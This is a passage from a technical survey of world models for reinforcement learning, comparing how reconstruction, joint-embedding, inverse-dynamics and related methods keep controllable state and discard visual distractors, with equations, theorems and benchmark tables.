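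Reconstruction has worked very well on standard benchmarks. DreamerV3 matched or exceeded specialised methods in most of the areas that Hafner and colleagues tested, including one set of games with deliberate visual distractions. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks, and it did so in all ten training runs. Performance improved steadily as the model grew from 12 million to 400 million parameters, and larger models needed less experience. Extra capacity may therefore offset some of the harm from modelling irrelevant detail, although Fu and colleagues' largest model still did much worse with a complex background than with a plain one.

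Dreamer-type models remain a standard starting point. StarWM and TaskSense both build on DreamerV3, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still describes it as strong across many benchmarks. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, September 2025) introduced DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* purely from recorded data.

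Dreamer 4 still learns its image codes by reconstruction, without using actions or rewards to decide what to keep. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) leaves Dreamer 4's encoder unchanged and trains a second one to sort the codes into four groups, based on whether the agent can control them and whether they predict reward, much as in the curtain example. This model scored 14% higher than Dreamer 4 on tasks without distractors, and changes to the background did not show up in the groups that predict reward.

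## Do world models that skip reconstruction keep the controllable state by themselves?

A joint-embedding world model, also called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), has no decoder, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the television. It turns the current image into a latent vector, called an embedding, and uses that vector and the action to predict the embedding of the next image. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as capturing the features most relevant to predicting the future instead of modelling everything. But a television programme can be easy to predict, so the most predictable features aren't necessarily the ones the agent controls.

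### Collapse, and how SIGReg prevents it

LeWorldModel consists of an encoder and a predictor, and its main loss is the squared prediction error:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \|\hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2.$$

An encoder can reduce this loss to zero by giving every image the same embedding, which is called representation collapse. A decoder guards against this because it can't reconstruct different images from the same embedding.

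Earlier JEPA world models prevented collapse with a fixed, pretrained image encoder (DINO-WM) or a loss with seven terms (PLDM). Maes and colleagues instead add a single loss term, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in *LeJEPA* (2025). It pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction.

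It is hard to test the shape of a cloud in 192 dimensions, so SIGReg tests it in one dimension at a time. It draws 1,024 random directions and projects every embedding in the batch onto each one, which gives a list of numbers $h_1, \dots, h_n$ per direction. It then measures how far each list is from a standard bell curve, using the Epps–Pulley statistic:

$$T = \int w(t)\,\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} e^{i t h_j} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt.$$

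The sum is the list's characteristic function, a kind of Fourier transform that fully describes a distribution, and $e^{-t^2/2}$ is the characteristic function of the bell curve. The weight $w(t)$ keeps the integral finite. If the encoder has collapsed, all the $h_j$ are equal, so the first term has size 1 at every $t$ while the second falls towards zero, and $T$ is large. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution whose projections all match the bell curve must be the full Gaussian. LeWorldModel minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}$, where SIGReg is the average of $T$ over the directions and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

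SIGReg constrains how the embeddings are distributed, but not what they represent. Suppose the television plays its 1,000 frames in a fixed loop, and the embedding is a single number. One encoder assigns a different number to each of the agent's five cells, and another assigns a different number to each frame. Both can reach zero prediction loss, because the current cell and action determine the next cell, and the current frame determines the next frame. But 1,000 values can match a bell curve much more closely than five can, so the encoder that ignores the agent has the lower total loss.

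The spread itself may also be weaker than intended. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) confined 64-dimensional embeddings to a smaller subspace and then adjusted them to make SIGReg as low as possible. In batches of 256, all embeddings confined to 48 dimensions passed the statistical test for an isotropic Gaussian, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Using more random directions didn't help the test detect the confinement, but using larger batches did. In a small batch, the measured spread along each direction varies by chance, which hides real differences between directions. These were worst cases, and the paper is about learning from still images rather than control. But Das and Chaudhari also found that, throughout training, real LeJEPA embeddings used far fewer dimensions than were available.

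### Predicting actions instead of spreading embeddings

*Sensorimotor World Models* replaces SIGReg with a one-step inverse model. Its method, SMWM, minimises

$$\|g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the forward model and $h$ is the inverse model. Both terms train the encoder.

If the encoder collapsed, $h$ would receive the same input every time, and its best output would be the average action. Its error would equal the variance of the actions, $\mathbb{E}\|a_t - \mathbb{E}[a_t]\|^2$. In the corridor, if "left" is −1, "right" is +1 and the agent chooses them equally often, the average is 0 and the error is 1. If the inverse model's error is below 1, the embeddings must contain some information about the action, so the encoder can't have collapsed completely.

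This argument doesn't rule out partial collapse, such as the mergers that a one-step inverse model allows, but the forward loss prevents some of these. For example, it rules out the modulo-3 encoder, because moving left from cells 0 and 3, which share a code, leads to two different codes. In the corridor, only an encoder that separates all five cells can bring both losses to zero. In the four-state system with two loops, however, $c$ and $d$ can still share an embedding, because both lead to $a$ whatever the agent does.

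The paper does not claim any of the Ex-BMDP guarantees for SMWM, which has continuous states and actions, predicts over one step, and does not limit what its embeddings contain.

#### Dots and triangles

The evidence for SMWM is therefore experimental. The simplest test uses a white image with a coloured dot that actions move horizontally and vertically. The embedding has 64 numbers, but after training, nearly all its variation lay along two directions. These formed a slightly distorted map of the dot's position. Without the inverse loss, every image had essentially the same embedding.

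The researchers then added more dots:

| Dots in the image | Controllable dimensions | Directions the embedding used |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each moved separately | 4 | 4 |
| Two that move together | 2 | 2 |
| One controlled, one moving at random | 2 | 2 |
| Two separate, one pair, one random | 6 | 6 |

Another test used a triangle that moved and turned. When the actions controlled only its position and it turned at random, a decoder trained afterwards drew a round blur in the right place. When the actions also controlled its rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. The images were of the same kind in both cases, so the difference came from what the agent could control.

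The forward loss explains why the random dot disappeared. The dot's next position is unpredictable, so encoding it raises the forward loss without helping to predict the action. But if the distractor is a television playing a fixed loop, a good enough forward model can predict every frame. Neither loss then clearly penalizes the encoder for keeping the frame, and the dot experiments didn't include a distractor like this.

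These tests also had no objects that the agent could move only indirectly. In Push-T, by contrast, a small round agent pushes a T-shaped block, and the agent's own movement usually reveals the action. The researchers tried to recover the block's angle from the embedding, scoring the result by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A linear formula scored 0.66 with SMWM's embedding and 0.93 with the embedding from the same network trained with SIGReg. A small neural network scored 0.88 and 0.99, respectively. SMWM therefore kept less information about a part of the state that the agent can control.

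#### Reaching a goal

LeWorldModel and SMWM both plan by sampling many action sequences, predicting the embedding each would lead to, and keeping the sequences whose predicted embeddings are closest to the embedding of a goal image. They then sample new sequences around the best ones and repeat.

In the paper's comparison, SMWM and SIGReg performed about equally at moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), positioning a two-jointed arm (Reacher) and Push-T. SMWM did much better at moving a cube with a robot arm (OGBench Cube), with 84% success against 59% for SIGReg. But the SIGReg version predicted from one past embedding, whereas the original LeWorldModel uses three on this task and has a reported success rate of 74%, so some of the difference may come from the set-up.

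SMWM also needs more tuning than SIGReg, which used the same weight on all four tasks. The best weight on SMWM's inverse loss ranged from 0.1 on TwoRoom to 30 on Push-T, and a weight of 0.1 on Reacher reduced planning to near-random performance.

### Giving distractors a separate part of the embedding

*CF-JEPA* keeps both SIGReg and the inverse loss, but splits the 192-dimensional embedding into a 128-dimensional controllable part $z^c$ and a 64-dimensional uncontrollable part $z^u$. A separate forward model predicts each part, and only the model for $z^c$ receives the action. The planner compares predictions with goals using only $z^c$.

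The inverse model also receives only $z^c$. A second inverse model learns to predict the action from $z^u$, while the encoder learns to remove the information in $z^u$ that makes this prediction possible. A gradient reversal layer produces these opposing updates by flipping the sign of the gradient as it passes back to the encoder.

In the corridor, the inverse loss pulls the agent's cell into $z^c$, and the adversarial loss pushes it out of $z^u$. The television can go in $z^u$, whose forward model doesn't need the action. No loss directly keeps the television out of $z^c$, but SIGReg discourages storing the same information in both parts, because two copies would be correlated and the target Gaussian has no correlations. The automatic door would have to go in $z^c$, since the model that predicts the agent's next cell doesn't receive $z^u$.

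#### Results with and without distractors

The researchers added coloured rectangles that slid along the edges of the image at constant random speeds without covering the task. They trained the models on images with these distractors and measured success rates on the same four tasks:

| Task | LeWorldModel, clean | SMWM, clean | CF-JEPA, clean | LeWorldModel, two distractors | SMWM, two distractors | CF-JEPA, two distractors |
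|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Push-T | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| OGBench Cube | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| TwoRoom | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Two small rectangles in the image made LeWorldModel fail on Reacher and Push-T, even though it has no decoder and its loss includes SIGReg. CF-JEPA was the only method that still worked on Reacher, where the thin arm covers few pixels.

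CF-JEPA performed worse than LeWorldModel on clean images of Reacher and Push-T. The researchers suggest that the inverse loss is responsible, because SMWM had a similar deficit. However, they copied the clean-image scores for the other two methods from the original papers. When *Sensorimotor World Models* compared SIGReg with the inverse loss under the same conditions, it found little difference on these two tasks, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

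CF-JEPA also did better on Push-T with distractors than without them. The researchers think this is because SIGReg requires both parts of the embedding to vary. A clean Push-T image contains nothing uncontrollable, so some useful information ends up in $z^u$, where the planner can't use it. When distractor rectangles are present, they can fill $z^u$ instead. In support of this, the researchers found that $z^c$ contained more information about the block after training with distractors, and that this model also reached 0.87 on clean images. A split of fixed size can therefore cause over-abstraction when there is nothing to filter out.

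The difference between CF-JEPA and SMWM grew as the researchers added more rectangles:

| Task and number of distractors | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, 2 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Push-T, 16 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Push-T, 32 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Push-T, 64 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| TwoRoom, 2 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| TwoRoom, 8 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| TwoRoom, 16 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| TwoRoom, 32 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Some SMWM training runs collapsed completely while others got only slightly worse, so its scores don't fall steadily. With 16 distractors on Push-T, the standard deviation across runs was as large as the average score. CF-JEPA didn't collapse in any setting tested.

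#### How much of the embedding each model uses

The participation ratio estimates how many directions an embedding uses. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 192 if all 192 directions share it equally. On Reacher the ratios were:

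| | LeWorldModel | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 48.2 | 3.7 | 42.3 |
| Two distractors | 2.2 | 1.0 | 12.9 |

SIGReg therefore failed to keep LeWorldModel's embeddings spread out once distractors appeared. Small batches may be part of the reason. These models trained on batches of 128 images, and Das and Chaudhari found in their tests that SIGReg is only weakly enforced when batches are small.

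A low ratio isn't always a problem. Reacher's state is two joint angles, and representing two angles as points on two circles takes four numbers, so SMWM's 3.7 on clean images is close to what the task needs. The ratio measures how many directions vary, but not whether they describe the arm, so the researchers also trained decoders on the finished embeddings. The decoders could redraw the arm from CF-JEPA's $z^c$, but produced only a blur from its $z^u$ and no arm from the other two models.

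#### A task that doesn't require seeing the robot

SMWM still scored 0.73 on Cube with 128 distractors, slightly above CF-JEPA's 0.70, but this task doesn't require visual information about the robot. The actions specify where the robot's hand should go, and separate software works out how to move the joints, so the planner mainly needs a meaningful embedding of the goal. Success stayed the same when the researchers covered the whole scene or pointed the camera away. SMWM's advantage over SIGReg on Cube is therefore also weaker evidence that it is better at extracting the controllable state from images.

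To test perception, the researchers used a task in which the actions set the robot's joint angles, so the model has to infer the arm's position from the image. With 16 distractors, CF-JEPA and SMWM scored similarly when the cube had to finish within 6 cm of the goal (0.83 and 0.79). When it had to finish within 3 cm, CF-JEPA scored 0.53 and SMWM 0.38. CF-JEPA's results varied a lot between its three training runs, so the size of its advantage is uncertain. All the tests used simulations and the same kind of sliding rectangle.

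### How a predictive model can lose an unstable motion

A JEPA can lose part of the controllable state even without distractors. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* studies unstable modes, which are motions that grow unless a controller corrects them. For example, when a pole is balanced upright, a slight tilt soon becomes a large one.

Suppose a system has two variables, and each action $a$ affects both:

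$$u_{t+1} = 1.2\,u_t + a_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = 0.5\,s_t + a_t.$$

Without any action, $s$ halves at every step, while $u$ grows by 20%. An encoder could drop $u$ and output only $s$, rescaled to have a variance of 1. The forward model can predict the next $s$ exactly from the current $s$ and the action, so the prediction loss is zero. If $s$ has a bell-shaped distribution in the data, the embedding also matches SIGReg's target, so both losses are as low as possible even though the encoder has dropped $u$.

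A controller that sees only this embedding can bring $s$ to zero without detecting that $u$ is growing. An initial $u$ of 0.01 would reach about 91 in 50 steps. The paper proves that a controller working from the embedding can stabilise a linear system only if the encoder keeps every motion that doesn't die out by itself. It also proves that the prediction and SIGReg losses can both reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable motion.

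This result shows what the loss allows, not what training will usually produce. The construction also uses an encoder with fewer outputs than there are state variables. In the example, a linear encoder with two outputs would have to keep $u$, because SIGReg would penalise a second output that was constant or copied the first. Image encoders usually have more outputs than these systems have variables, but the extra outputs could encode visual distractors.

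#### Reconstructing the action sequence

The proposed repair is to predict all the actions between two embeddings $H$ steps apart. A one-step inverse model isn't enough in the example, since $a_t = s_{t+1} - 0.5\,s_t$ reveals the action without $u$. Over two steps, starting from zero, the final values are

$$u_2 = 1.2\,a_0 + a_1, \qquad s_2 = 0.5\,a_0 + a_1.$$

The action pairs (2, 0) and (0, 1) both give $s_2 = 1$, so $s$ alone can't distinguish them. They give $u_2 = 2.4$ and $u_2 = 1$, so an encoder that supports exact reconstruction has to keep information about $u$.

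More generally, the paper proves that if the data contain varied enough actions and the reconstruction is exact, the encoder keeps every direction in which the actions can move the system within $H$ steps. This includes an unstable mode if the agent can affect it in that time. Exact reconstruction is impossible when the sequence has more action values than the embedding has dimensions, so in practice the loss encourages the encoder to keep these directions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

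Longer sequences make unstable modes easier to detect. After ten steps, the effect of the first action has grown to about 5.2 times its initial size in $u$ and shrunk to about 0.002 times its initial size in $s$. A second theorem shows that, under further conditions, the directions the actions affect most strongly approach the unstable ones as $H$ grows.

#### CartPole, Walker2D and PointMaze

The researchers tested this on three simulated systems, giving the encoder consecutive images and sensor readings. For CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, they used the learned model to compute a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a feedback controller based on a linear approximation of the dynamics near the upright position. The LQR failed in all ten trials with SIGReg and succeeded in all ten with action reconstruction.

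But a planner that repeatedly searched over action sequences balanced the pole in every trial with the same SIGReg models. The researchers conclude that the embeddings kept enough information for this kind of planning, but that the model's linear approximation was too poor for LQR. The experiment therefore shows a serious defect in the learned dynamics, but doesn't reproduce the complete loss of $u$ in the theorem.

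The difference was larger on Walker2D, a two-legged robot that has to keep correcting its gait. A planner using the true simulator moved it forward 14.43 metres on average. The planner moved it 9.15 metres with the learned model that used action reconstruction, and 0.06 and 0.66 metres with the two SIGReg models.

PointMaze, in which a point moves through a U-shaped maze, has no unstable motion. The search planner succeeded in 90% of trials with SIGReg and in 90% or 100% with whole-sequence reconstruction. LQR succeeded in 60% with SIGReg and 80% with whole-sequence reconstruction, a difference of two trials out of ten. Action reconstruction made little clear difference on this task, where nothing in the theory suggests it is needed.

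### Subtracting what all actions have in common

A model can also retain the agent's position but make almost no use of the action. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) trained models on a small grid with up to 60 flickering cells as distractors. They measured the distance between a model's predictions for different actions from the same state. With 30 distractors, the average distance fell from about 1.28 to 0.002 while the prediction loss kept improving. In the Atari game *Freeway*, the saved model with the lowest loss ignored the action in 17 of 36 runs.

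Their method splits the prediction into a part that doesn't depend on the action and a part that does:

$$\hat{z}_{t+1} = B(z_t) + \left[\Delta(z_t, a_t) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} \Delta(z_t, a')\right].$$

$B$ predicts how the scene will change on average, $\Delta$ is the adjustment for each action, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available actions. For example, suppose the agent is in cell 2 and the television will show frame 18 next. If the adjustments for left and right are (1, 18) and (3, 18), their mean is (2, 18). Subtracting this mean leaves (−1, 0) and (+1, 0), which no longer depend on the television.

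The cancellation is exact because anything that is the same for every action is also in the mean. This also holds for continuous actions, where the method averages over 16 sampled actions. The method can also work on models that are already trained. Li and colleagues applied it to models trained with TIA (the reward-based method from the previous section) and RePo. Almost nothing about the action's effect could be recovered linearly from the original predicted changes ($R^2$ at most 0.05), but after subtraction $R^2$ was between 0.19 and 0.52.

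The subtraction removes information about what the agent can't control from the predicted effect of an action, but not from the state itself, so the method doesn't produce a minimal state on its own. In *Freeway*, the part that remained after the subtraction contained no detectable information about the traffic, but a linear formula could still recover the traffic from the full embedding with an $R^2$ of about 0.87.

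The main limit is that the subtraction only removes distractors that behave the same way whatever the agent does. When Li and colleagues made the distractors move with the agent's actions, every version of the model reached its goals only about 56% of the time. With ordinary distractors, the new model reached goals on the grid about 92% of the time, compared with 57% for a standard predictor. They attribute this gain to the split into two parts rather than to the subtraction, and a planned test on larger control tasks found no benefit.

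### What the identifiability theorems establish

A model is identifiable if every encoder that minimises its loss recovers the true variables of the world, apart from some simple change such as a rotation. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved the first such result for JEPAs. They assume that the world's variables are independent and Gaussian and change gradually:

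$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$ is the correlation between consecutive values. The encoder $h$ must produce Gaussian embeddings, as SIGReg intends, while keeping consecutive embeddings as close together as possible. The only solutions are then rotations or reflections of the true variables, $h(z) = Qz$.

This is because nonlinear features change faster. If $\rho = 0.9$, a variable's correlation with its next value is 0.9, but the correlation is only $0.9^2 = 0.81$ for its quadratic feature and $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ for its cubic one. Any nonlinear distortion therefore moves consecutive embeddings further apart. Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within a broader class of worlds with independent variables, this guarantee holds only for Gaussian ones.

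The theorem recovers all the variables, including those the agent can't affect. If one of them describes the television, the best encoder has to keep it. The proof doesn't involve actions, so it provides no way to separate the variables the agent can affect from the others.

The theorem's assumptions also matter in practice. When the researchers sampled the joint angles in images of Reacher as the theorem requires, the true angles explained up to 95% of the variation in the embedding. With recordings of an agent carrying out tasks, they never explained more than 50%. The theorem also requires the embedding to have as many dimensions as the world has variables. When Klindt and colleagues used fewer, the encoder kept some directions almost intact and lost the others. They leave open which ones it keeps. If the same bias toward slow changes decides this, the encoder could keep a slowly changing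 television picture and lose a fast-moving agent.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) add actions in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*. They assume that the state follows $z_{t+1} = Az_t + Ba_t + \xi_t$, that states, actions and noise are Gaussian, and that each image reveals the full state. They prove that, under two further conditions, the best encoder and predictor recover the state and the average effect of every action, up to one shared rotation or reflection.

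The first condition concerns how much of each variable's next value the current state and action can predict. Let $R$ be the covariance of the predictable part, $Az_t + Ba_t$. The condition is

$$\lambda_{\min}(R) - \lambda_{\max}(R)^2 > 0,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. It ensures that even the least predictable true variable is more predictable than any nonlinear feature. Suppose the agent's position has a predictable share of 0.9 and the television has a separate variable. The television's share then has to be between $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$. If it is, the theorem guarantees that the encoder keeps the television. If the frames are random, the share is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. In neither case does it guarantee that the encoder keeps the agent and drops the television.

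The second condition is that the actions still vary in every direction in a given state. If a robot always does almost the same thing in that state, a model can have a low training loss and still be very wrong about the alternatives, which a planner needs to compare. Zhang and colleagues show that this error can grow in inverse proportion to the variation in the least-explored action.

Klindt and colleagues suggest that predicting actions, as SMWM does, might replace the Gaussian target and extend identifiability to variables with other distributions. They leave the proof to future work.

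## Do these representations make planning faster and generalisation better?

The identifiability theorems concern what an encoder learns, but they don't show whether an agent that uses the encoder does any better. Researchers often make four claims together. The first is that the encoder recovers the correct state, which in the corridor means one code per cell. The second is that planning gets easier, so the agent finds routes with less computation or fewer mistakes. The third is that the agent needs fewer steps of interaction to learn a task. The fourth is that its behaviour transfers to new goals or surroundings, so it can head for a different cell, or ignore a new television programme, without retraining.

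The first claim doesn't imply the others. An agent may spend more steps learning the encoder than it later saves on the task, and an encoder that ignores all 1,000 frames in its training data may still respond to a frame it has never seen. Echchahed and Castro argue that a compact state should help because it makes it easier for a network to approximate a good policy and leaves less irrelevant detail to overfit. Experiments are needed to show whether these benefits appear in practice, and most test only one or two of the claims.

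### Recovering the state

Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State in four settings in 2022, and mostly measured recovery:

| Experiment | Data | Result | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with nine positions | 14,000 moves in six hours | 99.8% accuracy in identifying the position | Recovery |
| Nine mazes, one of them controlled | 3,000 steps | Nearly perfect recovery of the agent's position | Recovery |
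| Mazes with reset actions | 25,000 steps | All 68 positions visited | Recovery, planning, and interactions needed to explore |
| Scans of a real house | 20,000 steps | Best at keeping position and at dropping camera height | Recovery |

None of these experiments measured how quickly an agent learned a rewarded task, which Lamb and colleagues left to future work.

The robot arm moved on a 3 × 3 grid with walls between some of the cells, and a camera took a picture after each move. The television played a looped video at double speed, and people sometimes walked past. For the last half hour, the researchers moved or removed some of the distractors. They then compared the learned transitions with the true ones. The error was 0.5% for AC-State, 16.6% for a one-step inverse model, and between 66% and 82% for three methods that reconstruct images, predict the next image or contrast images with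 one another.

The one-step model dropped the background about as well as AC-State did. Its errors came from merging the three positions in the middle row, the same kind of error as the modulo-3 codes made in the corridor. The image-reconstruction method merged positions in which the arm looked similar, and its codes identified the true position only 21% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

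In the second experiment, the camera showed nine mazes side by side, each with its own agent moving at random. The learner could identify the controlled agent only from the record of actions. If each agent can be in 68 positions, there are about $3 \times 10^{16}$ possible images, yet 3,000 steps were enough. This is good evidence that the amount of data needed needn't grow with the number of exogenous states, at least when the controllable part is a small maze.

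The house experiment is weaker evidence. The agent moved between fixed viewpoints while the camera's height changed at random, and AC-State kept the viewpoint and dropped the height. But the action the model had to predict was the viewpoint the agent moved to, so the training labels already contained information about position. In the robot experiment, the labels were only directions, such as "left".

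An inverse model might also recover the agent's body but miss the objects the agent can move. *Principled Offline RL in the Presence of Rich Exogenous Information* (Islam, Tomar and colleagues, 2022) tested this in two small grid worlds where the agent could push or pull a block. Its method, ACRO, is a multi-step inverse model for continuous states, without AC-State's bottleneck. After 500,000 samples, ACRO's representation contained the positions of the agent and the block, but not the noise.

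### Planning with a recovered state

Once an agent has recovered a small table of states, it can plan with little further work. In Levine and colleagues' ordinary maze, for example, both AC-State and ACDF produced reliable routes in every run.

Planning is harder with continuous states because many planners rely on distances between latent states. Suppose the corridor bends into a U, so that cells 0 and 4 are side by side with a wall between them. An encoder that outputs the agent's map coordinates gives its exact position, but a planner that minimises latent distance to cell 4 may leave the agent pushing against the wall in cell 0, even though the route is four moves in the other direction.

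In *PcLast*, Koul, Sujit and colleagues (2023) found this problem in simulated mazes. When they clustered the codes from ACRO's encoder, some clusters included positions on both sides of a wall. A planner that used distances between these codes failed in every case.

PcLast keeps ACRO's encoder and adds a second map, which turns each latent state into a new vector $\bar{s}$. Training shows the map pairs of states and asks whether the second really came $k$ steps after the first ($y = 1$) or is a random state ($y = 0$):

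$$P(y = 1 \mid \bar{s}_t, \bar{s}_{t+k}) = \sigma\left(e^{\alpha} - e^{\beta}\,\|\bar{s}_t - \bar{s}_{t+k}\|\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and training also sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The probability is high when the two vectors are close. In the bent corridor, cells 0 and 4 never appear one or two steps apart in the data, so training pushes their vectors apart and brings the vectors of neighbouring cells close together. The derivation assumes that the agent can return in as many steps as it took to go, which one-way doors would violate.

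The planner then groups the new vectors into clusters and records which clusters lead to which. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the next cluster on the way to the goal, and a search over action sequences finds a way to reach it. The success rates in three mazes, after training on 500,000 random steps in each, were:

| Planner | Hallway | Rooms | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using PcLast distances | 87% | 69% | 50% |
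| Five levels, with four sizes of cluster | 98% | 90% | 89% |

Five levels also made planning 3.8 times faster than two, at 0.07 instead of 0.265 milliseconds, although the success rate didn't improve significantly. The speed-up comes from planning with coarse clusters before fine ones. Both planners used the same representation, so the comparison doesn't show that planning is faster with a controllable state than with a larger one. The maze images showed only the agent's location, without distractors, so PcLast's advantage over ACRO here came from better distances.

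*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) reports a similar negative result for a pretrained LeWorldModel, the joint-embedding world model from the previous section. An inverse model trained to predict the action from two consecutive embeddings did so almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.993$). But planning worked poorly when the researchers drew a straight line from the start embedding to the goal embedding and used the inverse model to decode the actions along it. In the bent corridor, the midpoint of such a line can be inside the wall, where no action leads. The paper concludes that the hard part is finding a valid path between distant states, not decoding the actions. It replaces this method with a network that outputs the next action from the current state and the goal, so the agent doesn't have to search.

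A representation can also support planning without being minimal. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, the versions with an inverse loss and with SIGReg both planned better than a version trained only to predict the next embedding, which had nothing to prevent collapse, even though SIGReg doesn't favour what the agent can control. Preventing collapse was therefore necessary for planning in these tests, but the tests don't show that planning also requires dropping everything irrelevant.

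### Learning from fewer interactions

The clearest savings are in exploration. In the mazes with reset actions, a random agent reached at most a quarter of the 68 positions. The version of AC-State that plans its exploration reached 27 after 2,000 steps, 47 after 4,000, 63 after 8,000 and all 68 by 18,000. With encoders that reconstruct images, predict the next image or contrast images, the agent reached 20 to 25 positions. These encoders kept information about the other eight mazes, so the agent couldn't build a usable table for planning. PPE's success on the 40-step combination lock is further evidence that these representations help exploration.

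For tasks with a reward, the savings depend on what counts as an interaction. Koul and colleagues gave the policy-learning method PPO either raw images or the output of a frozen encoder, meaning one that no longer changes during policy learning. In the mazes, PPO trained for a million steps on images but only 100,000 steps with an encoder. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a position on a table, every version had 20,000 steps. The success rates, with a reward that gives feedback throughout the task, were:

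| Input to PPO | Hallway | Rooms | Spiral | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 7% | 8% | 11% | 86% |
| ACRO encoder | 10% | 23% | 23% | 84% |
| PcLast | 67% | 43% | 62% | 78% |

Counting the 500,000 recorded maze steps used to train the encoders, the fair comparison is 600,000 steps against a million. PcLast still did much better, although the standard errors were as large as 19 percentage points. ACRO's gains over raw images were small and uncertain. On the robot arm, neither encoder helped with this reward. Koul and colleagues suggest that images alone are good enough when there are no obstacles. When the arm received a reward only at the goal, ACRO reached 92% and PcLast 82%, against 68% for images.

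#### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings without interacting with the environment, so the question is how much it can learn from the same data.

Islam and colleagues give a theoretical reason why irrelevant information could harm offline learning. Many offline algorithms estimate the future reward of each action and repeatedly update the estimate to equal the next reward plus the best estimate one step later. Their guarantees usually require Bellman completeness, which means if the agent's function class can represent an estimate, it can also represent the updated one. Functions of the controllable state have this property, but they may lose it if they also depend on some exogenous information.

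For example, suppose an encoder keeps the agent's cell and whether the television screen is bright. Frames 17 and 18 are both bright, but 17 leads to another bright frame and 18 to a dark one. If the current estimate wrongly depends on brightness, the updated estimate should differ between the two frames. The encoder gives both frames the same code, so the agent can't represent that difference. Dropping the television completely would solve the problem. Keeping the entire frame would too, but it would make the state much larger.

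The experiments used recordings of a simulated cheetah, walker and humanoid, made by policies of varying skill. Each method trained an encoder, froze it, and passed its output to the same offline algorithm. The exception was DrQ, which trains the encoder along with the policy and relies on data augmentation, meaning small random changes to the training images. With plain backgrounds, the average returns over 12 datasets were:

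| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| ACRO | 416 |
| DrQ (augmentation) | 364 |
| HOMER's contrastive loss | 327 |
| CURL, which matches augmented copies of an image | 300 |
| One-step inverse model | 288 |
| DRIML, another contrastive method | 270 |

ACRO was best on 11 of the 12 datasets. The backgrounds were plain, so ignoring distractors can't explain much of this lead. The researchers then added still pictures, videos, and a grid of nine agents in which the actions controlled only one. Scores generally fell as the distractors became more varied, but ACRO stayed ahead.

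Their own follow-up test makes it less clear why ACRO did so well. They changed one part of the method at a time and compared the returns on three kinds of recording:

| Version | Random policy | Recordings of an agent still learning | Expert policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRO | 83 | 229 | 526 |
| One-step prediction | 95 | 241 | 188 |
| No later image (behaviour cloning) | 0.5 | 229 | 497 |
| With the gap $k$ as an input | 43 | 252 | 302 |

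One-step prediction did at least as well as ACRO on random data, even though those data satisfy the endogenous-policy condition exactly. On expert data, ACRO did far better than one-step prediction, but so did behaviour cloning, which predicts the expert's action from the current image alone. Islam and colleagues prove that the objectives of ACRO and behaviour cloning are equivalent when the expert is fixed and deterministic. Much of ACRO's advantage on expert data therefore probably comes from learning what the expert would do rather than from recovering the controllable state. The theory also requires $k$ as an input to the classifier, but adding it lowered the return on two of the three kinds of data.

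### Choosing the variables by hand

A learned encoder makes it hard to tell whether a good result comes from a smaller state or from another effect of the training loss. Giammarino, Manganaris and Qureshi (2026), in *Physics-informed Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning under Hybrid Contact Dynamics*, avoided this problem by choosing the state variables by hand. In their task, a simulated robot arm had to rearrange cubes. A high-level controller received the full state, including every cube's position, and chose a target for the robot. A low-level controller then produced the movements.

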